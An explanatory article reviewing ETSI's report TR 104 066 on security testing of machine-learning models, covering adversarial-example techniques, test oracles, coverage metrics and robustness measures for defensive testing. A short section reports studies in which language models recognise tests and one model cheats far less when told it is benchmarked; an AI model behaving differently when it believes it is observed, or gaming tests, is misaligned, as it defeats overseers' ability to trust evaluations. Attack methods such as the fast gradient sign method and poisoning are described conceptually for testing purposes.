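# ETSI's document on security testing of AI: GS SAI 003, published as TR 104 066

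## How the document came about and why AI needs its own security tests

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), numbered TR 104 066, is a 32-page technical report on how to test machine-learning models for security weaknesses. ETSI, a European standards body, began the work in October 2019 as GS SAI 003 and at first planned to publish it as a specification. No document appears to have been published under that number, so readers looking for GS SAI 003 will need TR 104 066, the published version of the same text. The report covers techniques for making test inputs, ways of judging the results, and measures of whether testing has gone far enough, but it sets no requirements.

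### ETSI's groups and document types

ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is a not-for-profit body in Sophia Antipolis, in southern France. ETSI (2019) counted more than 850 member organisations in 65 countries, including companies, research institutes and government bodies. The European Union officially recognises ETSI as one of its standards organisations.

Members draft documents in technical committees or in industry specification groups. A technical committee can contribute directly when the European Commission requests standards to support a law. An industry specification group has less standing. Its documents, for instance ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2020), carry a disclaimer that they represent the views of the members who took part and not necessarily those of ETSI as a whole. Both kinds of group can issue specifications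 and reports, which ETSI's *Standards, Specifications and Reports* distinguishes as follows.

| Document | Who approves it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Group Specification (GS) | Industry specification group | Requirements, explanation, or both |
| Group Report (GR) | Industry specification group | Information only |
| Technical Specification (TS) | Technical committee | Technical requirements |
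| Technical Report (TR) | Technical committee | Explanatory material |

A requirement, in this sense, is a sentence with "shall" that a product or process either meets or fails to meet. ETSI's drafting rules bar "shall", "must" and any equivalent wording from every part of a Technical Report. The clause explaining the verbs in TR 104 066 therefore omits "shall", while the same clause in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions*, a Technical Specification from the same committee, begins with it. TR 104 066 also has no normative references, which are other documents a user would have to follow to comply.

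TR 104 066 sets no requirements, so nobody can conform to it and an auditor cannot certify that a model meets it. A vendor can still truthfully say that it used techniques from the report.

### From planned specification to published report

ETSI announced its industry specification group on Securing Artificial Intelligence (ISG SAI) on 1 October 2019, with BT, Huawei, Telefónica, Cadzow Communications and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as founders. Testing was not among the three activities named in the announcement, but the group took it up at its first meeting, on 23 October. Martin Schneider of Fraunhofer FOKUS, a research institute in Berlin, became rapporteur, the person in charge of the draft. In slides from March 2020, ETSI (2020) scheduled a stable draft by the end of July and approval on 28 November. Of the group's first five projects, this was the only one that ETSI's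 *ISG SAI Activity Report 2019* described as a Group Specification; the other four were to be reports.

No document had appeared by the approval date. In a press release by ETSI (2021) that January, the group's chair, Alex Leadbeater of BT, still described testing as work in progress. The next dated record is from March 2023, when Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) drew up an inventory of standards work for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*. They listed the project as a "stable draft", the stage that ETSI had planned for July 2020, and gave its reference as DGR/SAI-003, in which GR stands for Group Report.

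So the change from specification to report happened between March 2020 and March 2023. ETSI's announcements and activity reports give no reason for it. The change may have mattered less than it seems, since a Group Specification can consist of explanation alone, and the group did not necessarily write requirements and then remove them. The published text is a survey of research methods, which suits a report. The group's threat ontology changed in the opposite direction, from Group Report to Technical Specification, so the group was not lowering its ambitions for all its documents.

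In December 2023 the group became a technical committee, TC SAI. According to ETSI (2023), the members wanted to be able to contribute directly to standardisation requests under EU laws such as the AI Act, which was then still in preparation. ETSI's *Technical Committee (TC) Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI) Activity Report 2023* lists security testing among the unfinished items transferred to the new committee. On 6 February 2024 the committee's chair presented its plans in *Current and Future Activities of ETSI TC SAI (Securing Artificial Intelligence)*, which included the "finalisation of draft GR SAI-003 as an ETSI TR" in collaboration with TC MTS, ETSI's committee for testing methods (Cadzow, 2024). This is the clearest link between the draft and the published report. It is unclear how much TC MTS contributed, as the published report's foreword credits only TC SAI.

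The project received a new reference, DTR/SAI-0015, and ETSI completed it on 10 July 2024. In the new committee's list, SAI-003 belongs to a different project, on collaborative AI, so searching by the old number can lead to the wrong project.

Because the report took nearly five years to draft, it describes research from about three years before its publication. The newest of its 43 references is a June 2021 conference paper on traffic-sign recognition, and 35 date from 2016 to 2020. The report does not mention large language models, although ChatGPT had been available for twenty months when the report was published.

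### Four differences from the testing of ordinary software

ETSI acknowledges that security testing of AI has something in common with security testing of other software, but gives four reasons why it needs different methods. (The slides of March 2020 gave three; the drafters later added the one about training data.) Two ordinary programs illustrate the contrast. One is a login form, and the other is a file parser, which reads a file, such as an image, and turns its contents into data that other software can use.

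A programmer writes the code that determines how a login form behaves. A tester who suspects a flaw can read the line that checks the password, type a fragment of database code into the user-name field, and see whether the form passes it to the database. Symbolic AI, in which people write the rules, is similar, but machine learning, which ETSI calls sub-symbolic, is not. The behaviour of a model that recognises traffic signs depends on numbers set by training, often millions of them. None of these numbers defines a stop sign, so a tester cannot find the weak spot by reading the code. A correct answer on one photograph is also poor evidence that the model will be right about another that differs by a few pixels. Flaws are harder to repair too, because the developer usually has to retrain the model instead of correcting a faulty line, and retraining may change its answers to other inputs. ETSI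 describes this difference in one general sentence, without an example.

ETSI is also concerned about systems that keep learning while in use, because their test results can go out of date. A file parser that crashes on a damaged image will normally crash on it again until someone installs a new version, so a tester can keep the file and test the parser with it after each release. But a spam filter that retrains itself on the messages its users report may block a fraudulent message on Monday and let it through on Friday, after attackers have marked a few thousand similar ones as harmless. Monday's test result, though correct at the time, would no longer apply. Bezombes and colleagues add that checking the quality of incoming data in real time is very hard, and that attackers can easily corrupt a model during continuous learning.

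ETSI calls this problem "non-determinism", which is not quite the right name. A model whose parameters no longer change will usually give the same answer to the same input, so it hardly has this problem. ETSI's entry also doesn't mention that answers can vary because many text-generating models deliberately use randomness to choose their words.

It can also be harder to decide whether an AI system has passed a test. A tester who types a wrong password into a login form knows beforehand that the form should reject it, and with the parser, a crash is enough to show failure. But if a bank's model estimates a 12 per cent risk that a certain applicant will default, nobody knows the right figure for that applicant, so nobody can mark the answer right or wrong. Testers call whatever decides that a test has passed or failed a "test oracle", and the lack of one is the test oracle problem. ETSI claims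 only that developers do not know all expected results in advance. They do know some, because they set aside labelled examples for testing. A security tester, however, works with new inputs, often thousands generated by a program, and these may lack reliable labels. Scientific simulations have the same problem, and some of the remedies in the report come from ordinary software testing, including one that ETSI traces to a 1998 article.

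The last difference is the role of data. A parser's behaviour comes from its code, which a reviewer can inspect, and normally doesn't change with the inputs it has processed. A model's behaviour also depends on its training data, so an attacker can plant a hidden fault without changing any code. In one form of this attack, known as poisoning, the attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a small yellow sticker to the training set and labels them "speed limit". The model may then still recognise stop signs without the sticker and pass every test that doesn't include it. ETSI concludes that security testing should cover the training data as well as the model.

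The published report does not act on that conclusion. It has no technique for inspecting a training set and no procedure for repeating tests on a model that keeps learning. Its techniques almost entirely address learned behaviour that nobody can read from the code, and the lack of a test oracle.

### The test loop and its limits

The thing under test is the ML component, meaning the trained model apart from the system around it. ETSI treats the parts of the testing process in separate chapters. Put in sequence, with the traffic-sign model as an example, they form a loop:

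1. The tester makes a test case, an input that may expose a weakness. This could be a photograph of a stop sign with faint noise added to it.
2. The tester runs the component on this input and records the answer.
3. A test oracle supplies the verdict. If the model still answers "stop", the test has passed. If it now answers "speed limit", the test has failed.
4. A test adequacy criterion, a measure of whether testing has been sufficient, shows how far the work has got. It may count how much of the network the inputs have exercised so far, or estimate how large an alteration the model can withstand.
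5. If the measure has reached a target that the tester set beforehand, testing ends. If not, the tester returns to the first step with new inputs.

In the report, a test fails if it finds a vulnerability and passes if it finds none, so a pass does not prove that no vulnerabilities exist. The report covers the design, execution and evaluation of tests but not their planning and control, so it gives no guidance on who should do the testing or how much effort a given model deserves.

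TR 104 066 covers a narrower range of attacks than its title suggests. ETSI defines a security issue as one that lets an adversary violate confidentiality, integrity or availability. In the inventory by Bezombes and colleagues, attacks on confidentiality include stealing a model or information about its training data, and attacks on availability include inputs that make a model compute for an unusually long time. The techniques in TR 104 066 are mostly used to find one kind of attack on integrity, small changes to an input that produce a wrong answer. Vulnerability to such changes is also a robustness problem, which matters even when no attacker is present, and ETSI notes that it can become a safety problem.

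The published report is also limited to components that use machine learning. In early 2020, ETSI's slides on the project referred to "AI-based systems", while its activity report referred to "AI-based components". ETSI states that testers also need to examine how the component works with the rest of the system, as they would with any software, but it excludes this integration testing from the report.

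This exclusion can make test results overstate or understate the risk. In a car, the sign-reading model receives pictures through a camera and image-processing software, then sends its output to a controller that may also use a map. An alteration that fools the model on a tester's computer may fail when the picture comes through the camera. Even if it works, another part of the car may limit the damage. Bezombes and colleagues give the example of a supervising system that deactivates a self-driving car when it detects abnormal conditions. But a model that has passed every component test may still be exposed through an interface that lets an attacker swap the pictures or replace the model.

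## How test inputs are made and how a test is judged passed or failed

ETSI describes three methods from ordinary software testing for making test inputs, and twenty that search for adversarial examples. These are inputs altered slightly and deliberately to make a model give a wrong answer. ETSI also lists four kinds of test oracle, the means of deciding whether a test has passed. All four can pass a faulty model, and most can also fail a sound one.

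### Techniques from software testing

Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically altered inputs to see whether any of them makes it fail. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps any input that reaches new parts of the code and alters it further. This works well for a file parser, whose code has many branches, but a neural network runs nearly the same code on every picture. TensorFuzz, a 2018 tool by Odena and Goodfellow, adds random noise to existing pictures and instead counts an input as new if the activity it causes inside the network is far enough from any recorded before.

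Metamorphic testing starts from a case that the model has already passed. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the answer, then checks for that effect. In ETSI's example, adding 2π to x should leave sin x the same, so a tester can check a sine program without knowing the value of any sine. For a bank's credit model, the expected relation between input and answer would have to come from banking. For example, a higher income, with all else equal, should not raise the estimated risk of default. ETSI warns that such relations can be hard to find for complex problems. It groups fuzzing and metamorphic testing under "mutation testing", which may confuse software testers, who use that name for planting faults in a program to see whether its tests detect them.

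Researchers now test language models in a similar way. In one test from *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), a language model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that none of the original options is correct, then adds "None of the above" as the right answer. If the rewriting accidentally leaves an old option correct, the test will wrongly fail a tested model that chooses it.

In differential testing, the tester runs the same input on two systems that do the same job and looks for differences in their outputs. Testers of ordinary software generate these inputs at random. In 2017, Pei and colleagues adapted the method to neural networks by using the gradients of both to search directly for inputs on which the networks disagree. A gradient shows how an output changes when each input number changes slightly. They also used neuron coverage to guide the search.

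### A worked adversarial example

To find an adversarial example, a tester takes an input that the model classifies correctly and looks for a small alteration, or perturbation, that changes the answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced one of the simplest ways to do this, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, and J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct one. The gradient ∇J shows whether raising each input number would raise or lower the loss. The tester uses only the sign of each gradient entry and changes every input number by the same amount, ε, in the direction that increases the loss.

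Suppose a classifier multiplies three input numbers by the weights 2, −1 and 0.5, adds the results, and outputs "stop sign" if the total is above zero. To lower the total, the tester reduces the numbers with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight. The calculation below uses a step of 0.3.

| Weight | Original input | Altered input | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
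| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| −1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| **Total score** | | | **1.0** | **−0.05** |

The score falls below zero, so the classifier no longer outputs "stop sign". No input changed by more than 0.3, but all three changes lowered the score, by 1.05 in total. With more inputs, a much smaller step is enough. If a model had 1,000 inputs and weights with an average size of 1, a step of 0.001 in each input would move the score by 1. Goodfellow and colleagues use this to explain why imperceptible changes to a picture, which consists of many thousands of numbers, can change a model's output.

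Random noise is much less effective. If the tester moved each of the three numbers by 0.3 in a random direction, only one of the eight possible combinations would change the answer, and that chance shrinks as the number of inputs grows. Fuzzing with random noise is therefore a weak way to find adversarial examples. Training on random noise is also of limited use as a defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on randomly altered images of handwritten digits, and the fast gradient sign method still fooled it at least 86 per cent of the time. When they trained it on adversarial examples instead, the figure was 17.9 per cent.

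For a linear classifier like the one above, the method finds the most damaging change that the step allows. For a neural network it only approximates that change, but the approximation is often good enough. With a step of 0.25, it made one network misclassify 89.4 per cent of the digits. ETSI says that the step should be small enough to go undetected and cites this 0.25, which is a poor example because it is a quarter of the range from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues justified it by saying that people can still read the digits, not that they would miss the change.

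### Three ways to measure a perturbation

Testers measure the size of a perturbation with a norm. The L0 norm counts how many numbers in the input changed, L2 gives the Euclidean length of the change, and L∞ gives the largest change to any one number. In the worked example, the three norms are 3, about 0.52 and 0.3.

The choice of norm determines which changes count as small. Changing only the first number, from 0.5 to −0.05, would also flip the answer. This change is smaller than the previous one under L0 (1 instead of 3) but larger under L∞ (0.55 instead of 0.3). L0 therefore suits an attacker who can change a few pixels completely, and L∞ suits one who spreads faint noise over the whole picture.

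Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that none of the three norms fully matches what people see. Rotating a photograph of a sign by a few degrees may change nearly every pixel, but a person still sees the same sign. Norms suit text even less well, since inserting the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

### What each technique costs

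ETSI's comparison table covers all twenty techniques for making adversarial examples. Twelve require full knowledge, meaning access to the model's internals, and eight need only its inputs and outputs. The table also rates each technique's computing cost, its use of queries to the model, and the quality of its examples, by which ETSI means how close they stay to the original. Half of the techniques are "targeted", meaning the tester can choose which wrong answer the model gives, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign.

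| Technique | Access needed | Computational efficiency | Query efficiency | Quality of examples | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | Full | High | High | Low | Yes |
| Carlini/Wagner | Full | Low | Low | Very high | Yes |
| Square Attack | Inputs and outputs only | Medium | Low | Medium | No |

The fast gradient sign method needs little computation because it takes one gradient calculation and one step, but a larger step does not necessarily make it much stronger. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, gives error rates of about 63 to 69 per cent on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for steps from 2 to 32 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The basic iterative method, also in ETSI's table, improves on this by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient each time.

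The Carlini/Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong answer. It does so by minimising this sum:

‖x′ − x‖ + c · f(x′)

The first term is the size of the perturbation. The function f falls to zero or below once the model gives the wrong answer the tester wants, and c sets the balance between the two aims. The search is slow but precise. In an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made an image classifier give wrong answers by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which nobody could see. ETSI notes that the attack always succeeds because it has no upper limit on the perturbation. The useful result for a tester is therefore how large a change the attack needed.

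The extra computing that stronger techniques need can decide whether a test gives the right verdict. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel) reported that defensive distillation worked against both the fast gradient sign method and another technique in ETSI's table, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack. This defence trains a second network on the probabilities that a first network produces. Initial tests had suggested that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95 to 0.5 per cent. A month later, Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples for every image they tried on networks with this defence. A tester who had used only the two weaker techniques could have passed a network that was still vulnerable. TR 104 066 does not recommend any technique or combination, so a vendor could choose the weakest.

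The Square Attack is for testers who cannot see inside the model. It makes random changes to square patches of the picture, guided by the model's outputs, and stops as soon as the model gives a wrong answer. The Boundary Attack, which also uses only the model's outputs, starts with a change large enough to make the model get the picture wrong, then gradually reduces it.

ETSI's ratings are only a rough guide. It does not define "low" or "high" or give any measurements, and its text contradicts the table in several places:

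- The text credits the Square Attack with high query efficiency, which the table rates as low.
- The text describes a technique called GenAttack as needing fewer queries than one called ZOO, but the table rates ZOO as more efficient.
- The text says that examples from SPSA, which estimates gradients from queries, are often worse than those from other attacks, but the table rates their quality as high.
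- The table lists the fast gradient sign method only as targeted, although the text gives formulas for both kinds of attack.

A tester without access can also train a substitute model, attack it with full-knowledge techniques, and try the resulting examples on the real one. This can work because adversarial examples often transfer between models, even those with different designs and training data. ETSI concludes that it makes sense to build a database of such examples. However, stored examples can be a much weaker test than new ones. Goodfellow and colleagues found that examples made for their original network fooled it 89.4 per cent of the time, compared with 40.9 per cent for examples made using a network they had trained to resist attack.

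### How test oracles give false verdicts

A statistical oracle checks whether a model's outputs, as a group, have the properties a tester would expect, and gives a probability instead of a definite verdict. If 12 per cent of a bank's past borrowers defaulted, for example, the model's estimates for similar applicants should average about 12 per cent. A model that confused low-risk applicants with high-risk ones could still produce the right average and pass. A sound model will also fail about 50 in 1,000 tests by chance if the tester treats any result with a probability below 5 per cent as a failure. Averages are a particularly weak check on security, because an attacker may need only one input that works.

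The not-a-number check detects calculations with undefined results, such as zero divided by zero, which many programming languages report as "NaN". It rarely gives a false alarm, since a model should not normally produce such a result. But it misses every wrong answer that comes from a valid calculation, such as when the model confidently labels a stop sign "speed limit".

When a second system serves as the reference, ETSI assumes that the system under test is at fault whenever the two disagree. ETSI warns that errors in the reference can cause both false failures and false passes. A sound model fails when only the reference is wrong, and a faulty one passes when both systems make the same mistake. ETSI doesn't connect this warning with its own discussion of how adversarial examples transfer between models. An adversarial example that fools both systems produces no disagreement, so this method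 can miss the attacks that transfer most easily. Language models also share mistakes. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that errors in everyday reasoning were remarkably consistent across the models tested, even on individual questions.

A metamorphic test can fail a sound model if the relation it uses is wrong. A mirror image of a stop sign is still a stop sign, but a mirrored "turn left" sign should become "turn right". The usual way of judging adversarial examples also depends on a relation, because the tester assumes the perturbation is too small to change the correct answer. That may not be true if the perturbation is large enough.

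A model can also satisfy a relation while being consistently wrong. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 language models five times on a graduate economics exam. When the models did not have to explain their answers, accuracy was 0.55 and consistency was 0.86, where 1 means the same answer every time. Adding an irrelevant detail to the questions cut accuracy to 0.44 but left consistency almost unchanged at 0.87. A tester who checked only whether the answers stayed the same would have missed the drop in accuracy. ETSI's advice to start from cases that the model has passed helps to prevent this, but only if the tester has another way to know the right answer.

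When the right answers are available, repeating and varying the questions makes a test much stricter. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four similar ones. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related questions. Part of such a drop is arithmetic, because a model with an independent 97 per cent chance of being right each time will get four answers in a row right only about 89 per cent of the time. The exam has no attacker, but the result matters for security because an attacker can often try again. TR 104 066 gives no advice on how many times to run the same test.

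### Systems that recognise a test

ETSI warns in a short note that a system must not be designed to recognise the adversarial examples in a test and bypass its normal operation to pass. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar, detecting emissions tests and reducing pollution only while they lasted. ETSI doesn't explain how a tester could detect such cheating. Its proposed database could make cheating easier, since a vendor with access to the stored examples could train a model to handle just those. Making new inputs for each test and keeping them from the vendor would reduce the risk.

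The note covers only deliberate design, but language models may recognise tests without being designed to. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that 12 models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use, scoring 0.76 to 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently. However, in a small, tentative experiment, peralice (2026) found in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that telling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 it was in a benchmark cut its rate of cheating from 34 to 7 per cent.

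### Threats without a test

Because nearly all the techniques look for wrong answers, mostly misclassified images, several well-known threats have no test method at all.

Poisoning is the clearest omission, since ETSI calls for testing training data. The word "poisoning" appears only once in the document, in the title of a 2019 paper that ETSI cites on the transfer of adversarial examples. Searching for small perturbations won't reliably reveal poisoning, because a tester who adds faint noise to ordinary photographs may never produce anything like the yellow sticker that sets off a poisoned model.

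ETSI's document comes closer to covering model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it. A tester who trains a substitute model on the real model's answers is already carrying out much of this attack. But the document describes the substitute only as a way to make adversarial examples, and gives no way to measure how closely it matches the real model or how many queries were used to train it.

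TR 104 066 also has no test for leakage of training data. One such test would compare the model's confidence on records from its training set with its confidence on similar records outside that set. A consistent difference could let an attacker work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set.

The last major gap is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read, such as a web page or an email. Measuring the size of a perturbation is little help here, because the attacker may add a whole paragraph. A test needs to check whether the system follows the hidden instructions. The age of ETSI's sources may explain this omission, but it hardly explains the lack of a test for poisoning, which was already an established research topic. Developers of language models now test for prompt injection separately, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra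 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on it. ETSI has since recognised some of the missing threats in another standard. arc42's summary of that standard, *ETSI EN 304 223*, lists indirect prompt injection and two ways of extracting information about training data.

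## How the report measures whether testing has been sufficient

A tester can use two kinds of measure from TR 104 066 to decide when to stop testing: coverage of the network and robustness to altered inputs. ETSI warns against relying on coverage alone and suggests setting a target for robustness.

### From lines of code to neurons

Code coverage is the share of a program that ran during testing. If a file parser has 1,000 lines and the test files make 800 of them run, its line coverage is 80 per cent. The tests cannot have revealed a fault in the other 200 lines, so the tester knows where to look next. Full coverage doesn't prove that the program is correct, since a line that works for one value may fail for another.

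Code coverage is almost useless for a neural network. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of 15 networks, and those ten ran all of the code every time. They proposed measuring the share of neurons that the inputs activate instead. A neuron is a small unit that combines numbers from the previous layer of the network and outputs another number, and it counts as active if its output exceeds a threshold. With the threshold at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same ten inputs never activated more than 34 per cent of a network's neurons, and in one image classifier they activated only 0.3 per cent.

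The analogy between neurons and lines of code is loose, because an untested line may contain a fault of its own, whereas a network's mistake usually arises from many neurons together. Pei and colleagues justified their measure with research suggesting that each neuron tends to detect a separate feature, but acknowledged that this is not always so.

Neuron coverage also treats a neuron as either on or off. ETSI therefore lists three finer measures, which compare each neuron's values in testing with its range on the training data:

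- Neuron coverage = active neurons / |N|
- k-multisection neuron coverage = S / (k · |N|)
- Neuron boundary coverage = (L + U) / (2 · |N|)
- Strong neuron activation coverage = U / |N|

Here |N| is the number of neurons. For the k-multisection measure, the tester divides each neuron's training range into k equal sections, and S is the number of sections that at least one test reaches. U is the number of neurons that some test pushes above their training maximum, and L is the number pushed below their minimum. Two further measures look at the most active neurons in each layer. Top-k neuron coverage counts the neurons that were among the k most active in their layer, and top-k neuron patterns counts the different combinations of these neurons.

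### A worked example and an error in the formula

Suppose a network has only two neurons, A and B, and the tester runs three tests with k set to 4.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Range in training | 0 to 8 | 0 to 4 |
| Test 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Test 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Test 3 | 10 | 0 |

A's sections are each 2 wide and B's are each 1 wide. A's values of 1 and 0 both fall in its first section, and its value of 10 falls outside the range. B's values fall in its first and third sections. The tests reached three of the eight sections, so k-multisection coverage is 3/8. Only A went above its training maximum and neither neuron went below its minimum, so strong activation coverage is 1/2 and boundary coverage is 1/4.

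Full boundary coverage may be impossible. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that output zero whenever their weighted total is negative. If A and B are ReLUs, no test can push their outputs below their minimum of 0, so boundary coverage can never exceed 1/2 and a tester could not reach a target of 80 per cent.

A more serious problem is that neuron coverage can fall when tests are added. ETSI counts a neuron only if its value is above the threshold "for all elements from the test input set". With two neurons, A and B, and a threshold of 0, a first test that activates only A gives a coverage of 1/2. If a second test activates only B, neither neuron has been active in every test, so coverage falls to 0, although the two tests together have exercised more of the network than the first alone. If a neuron counted when any test activated it, coverage would rise to 2/2.

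The error comes from the original paper. Pei and colleagues printed the symbol for "for all" in their formula, but in their experiments they counted a neuron as covered if it was active for "at least one input". Their algorithm also tracks which neurons have been activated and looks for inputs that activate others. *RobOT*, a 2021 paper on testing, uses the "at least one" definition too. ETSI repeats the mistake in both words and symbols, so a programmer who follows the text exactly will build a measure that gives varied tests lower scores.

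*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) argues that coverage should never fall when a tester adds tests, and that it needs a known maximum to show when to stop. The paper criticises a newer measure, neural coverage, which is based on how widely the neurons' values vary. For example, if two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding tests with the values 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. ETSI's printed formula for neuron coverage has a maximum, but it can also fall when tests are added. The corrected formula meets both requirements.

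### Surprise adequacy

Surprise adequacy measures how much a test input differs from the training data by comparing the activation values they produce in the model. An input's list of activation values is called its activation trace. A photograph of a stop sign covered in snow might produce an unusual trace even if the model still recognises the sign.

The likelihood-based version estimates how densely the training traces cluster around the new trace, then takes the negative logarithm of that density. A density of 0.1 gives a surprise of about 2.3, and a density of 0.001 gives about 6.9. This needs a lot of computation, so testers usually restrict it to one layer and leave out neurons whose values hardly vary.

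The distance-based version takes less computation. It divides one distance by another, but ETSI defines only the first, which is the distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace of the class the model predicts. In the original definition, the second is the distance from that training trace to the nearest one of a different class. If the first distance is 2 and the second is 4, the surprise is 0.5. A higher value means the input is further from its predicted class, relative to the gap between classes.

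Both versions score a single input. ETSI doesn't explain how to combine the scores into a measure for a whole set of tests, so the scores can help a tester choose inputs but not decide when to stop testing.

### Does higher coverage mean better testing?

ETSI's warning about coverage is based on *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019). The researchers trained 25 image classifiers, attacked them with three techniques, and retrained each one separately on the adversarial examples from each technique. They then compared eight coverage criteria with measures of robustness across the resulting 100 models. The correlation between neuron coverage and one robustness measure, the CLEVER score, was between −0.16 and −0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1, so models with higher coverage were, if anything, slightly less robust. The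 only positive correlation was a weak one, for strong activation coverage on one of the two datasets.

This result is weaker evidence against coverage than it looks. Dong and colleagues ran the same test images on each model, so the differences in coverage came from the models, not the testing, and even very thorough testing doesn't make a weak model strong. Their other result is more relevant to testers, because it showed that retraining on adversarial examples that raised coverage by more did not make the model correspondingly more robust.

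A year later, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, modified two attack techniques to favour images that activate more neurons, and generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight models. Higher neuron coverage correlated strongly with finding more defects in only 2 of 64 comparisons, and the correlation was negative in 33. In 44 of the 64, images also tended to be less natural when coverage was higher. Some loss was to be expected, because the same small alteration had to serve two aims. The researchers concluded that coverage is a poor goal for generating tests, but they did not call it useless. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, cite an earlier finding that gradient-based testing is more effective than coverage-driven testing.

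Those experiments used image and driving models. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested coverage on language models with between 12 million and 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They took 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly and made two altered versions of each: an adversarial one that changed the model's answer, and one with harmless noise, such as a misspelling, that did not. If coverage were good at revealing errors, the adversarial texts should have raised it much more than the noisy ones. On average they raised it by only about 0.3 percentage points more, so nearly all of the gain came from adding new texts of any kind. For example, in Llama-type models, strong activation coverage rose by 22.6 points with the adversarial texts and by 21.8 points with the noisy ones.

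The same study also has the best recent evidence in favour of coverage. Ren and colleagues compared varied sets of texts with sets made by repeatedly altering a few originals, and coverage ranked them as expected in 26 of 33 cases. It also ranked sets containing one class against sets containing two as expected in 30 of 33 cases. Coverage could therefore help a tester notice that a test set lacks variety, for example because it has hardly any stop signs. However, a varied test set is not necessarily sufficient, and Kim and colleagues warn against treating coverage and diversity as equivalent.

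Coverage can also help to find errors when testers combine several criteria. Ren and colleagues generated 10,000 altered texts with each of several methods and counted how many changed a model's answer:

| Method | Adversarial examples per 10,000 texts |
|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 |
| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Guided by boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Guided by strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
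| Guided by all three | 2,045 |

Neuron coverage alone found 15 more errors than random changes, a difference that could easily be chance. All three together found 29 per cent more and took about 265 seconds of computing. That is a worthwhile improvement for a tester who already has access to the model's internals. The result supports using coverage to look for errors, but it doesn't show that coverage can be used to decide when enough testing has been done.

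### Robustness targets as stop criteria

ETSI's alternative is to measure robustness directly and stop testing when it reaches a preset target. A model is locally robust at an input if no alteration up to a certain size changes its answer. The traffic-sign classifier from the earlier example shows how local robustness relates to the Lipschitz constant, ETSI's first robustness measure. That classifier had weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, gave one picture a score of 1.0, and answered "stop sign" for any score above zero.

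The Lipschitz constant, L, is the smallest number for which this always holds:

size of change in output ≤ L · size of change in input

If we measure the size of an input change by its largest single component, the constant for this classifier is the sum of the absolute values of its weights, 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5. A change of 0.3 can therefore move the score by at most 0.3 × 3.5 = 1.05, which is exactly how far the fast gradient sign method moved it. Reducing the score from 1.0 to zero takes a change of at least 1.0 / 3.5, or about 0.286, so the classifier is locally robust at this picture against any smaller change.

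ETSI states that a network with a smaller constant can generally be considered more robust. This can mislead, because the constant also depends on the scale of the scores. If a developer doubled all three weights, the constant would rise to 7 and the picture's score to 2.0, but the classifier would give the same answers and the smallest harmful alteration would still be about 0.286. A target for the constant is of little use unless the tester also considers how far the scores are from the point where the answer changes.

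ETSI's claim in a note that the constant is "in general independent of the number of layers" is also doubtful. The standard calculation multiplies the constants of successive layers. Dong and colleagues, whom ETSI cites for the calculation within a layer, explain this for simple networks. Three layers with a constant of 2 each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and ten layers give 1,024. ETSI's claim would be right if every layer had a constant of 1. The product is only an upper limit, since the worst changes in each layer may not coincide, but for a deep network it can be so high that it guarantees almost nothing.

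The CLEVER score avoids this problem because it covers only the area around one input, although ETSI puts it under a heading about the global Lipschitz constant. The method samples how steeply the model's scores change at points near the input, uses extreme value statistics to estimate the steepest slope, and from this estimates the smallest alteration that could change the answer. ETSI presents the result as a lower limit, below which the answer stays the same, but it is only an estimate of that limit because the samples may miss the steepest point.

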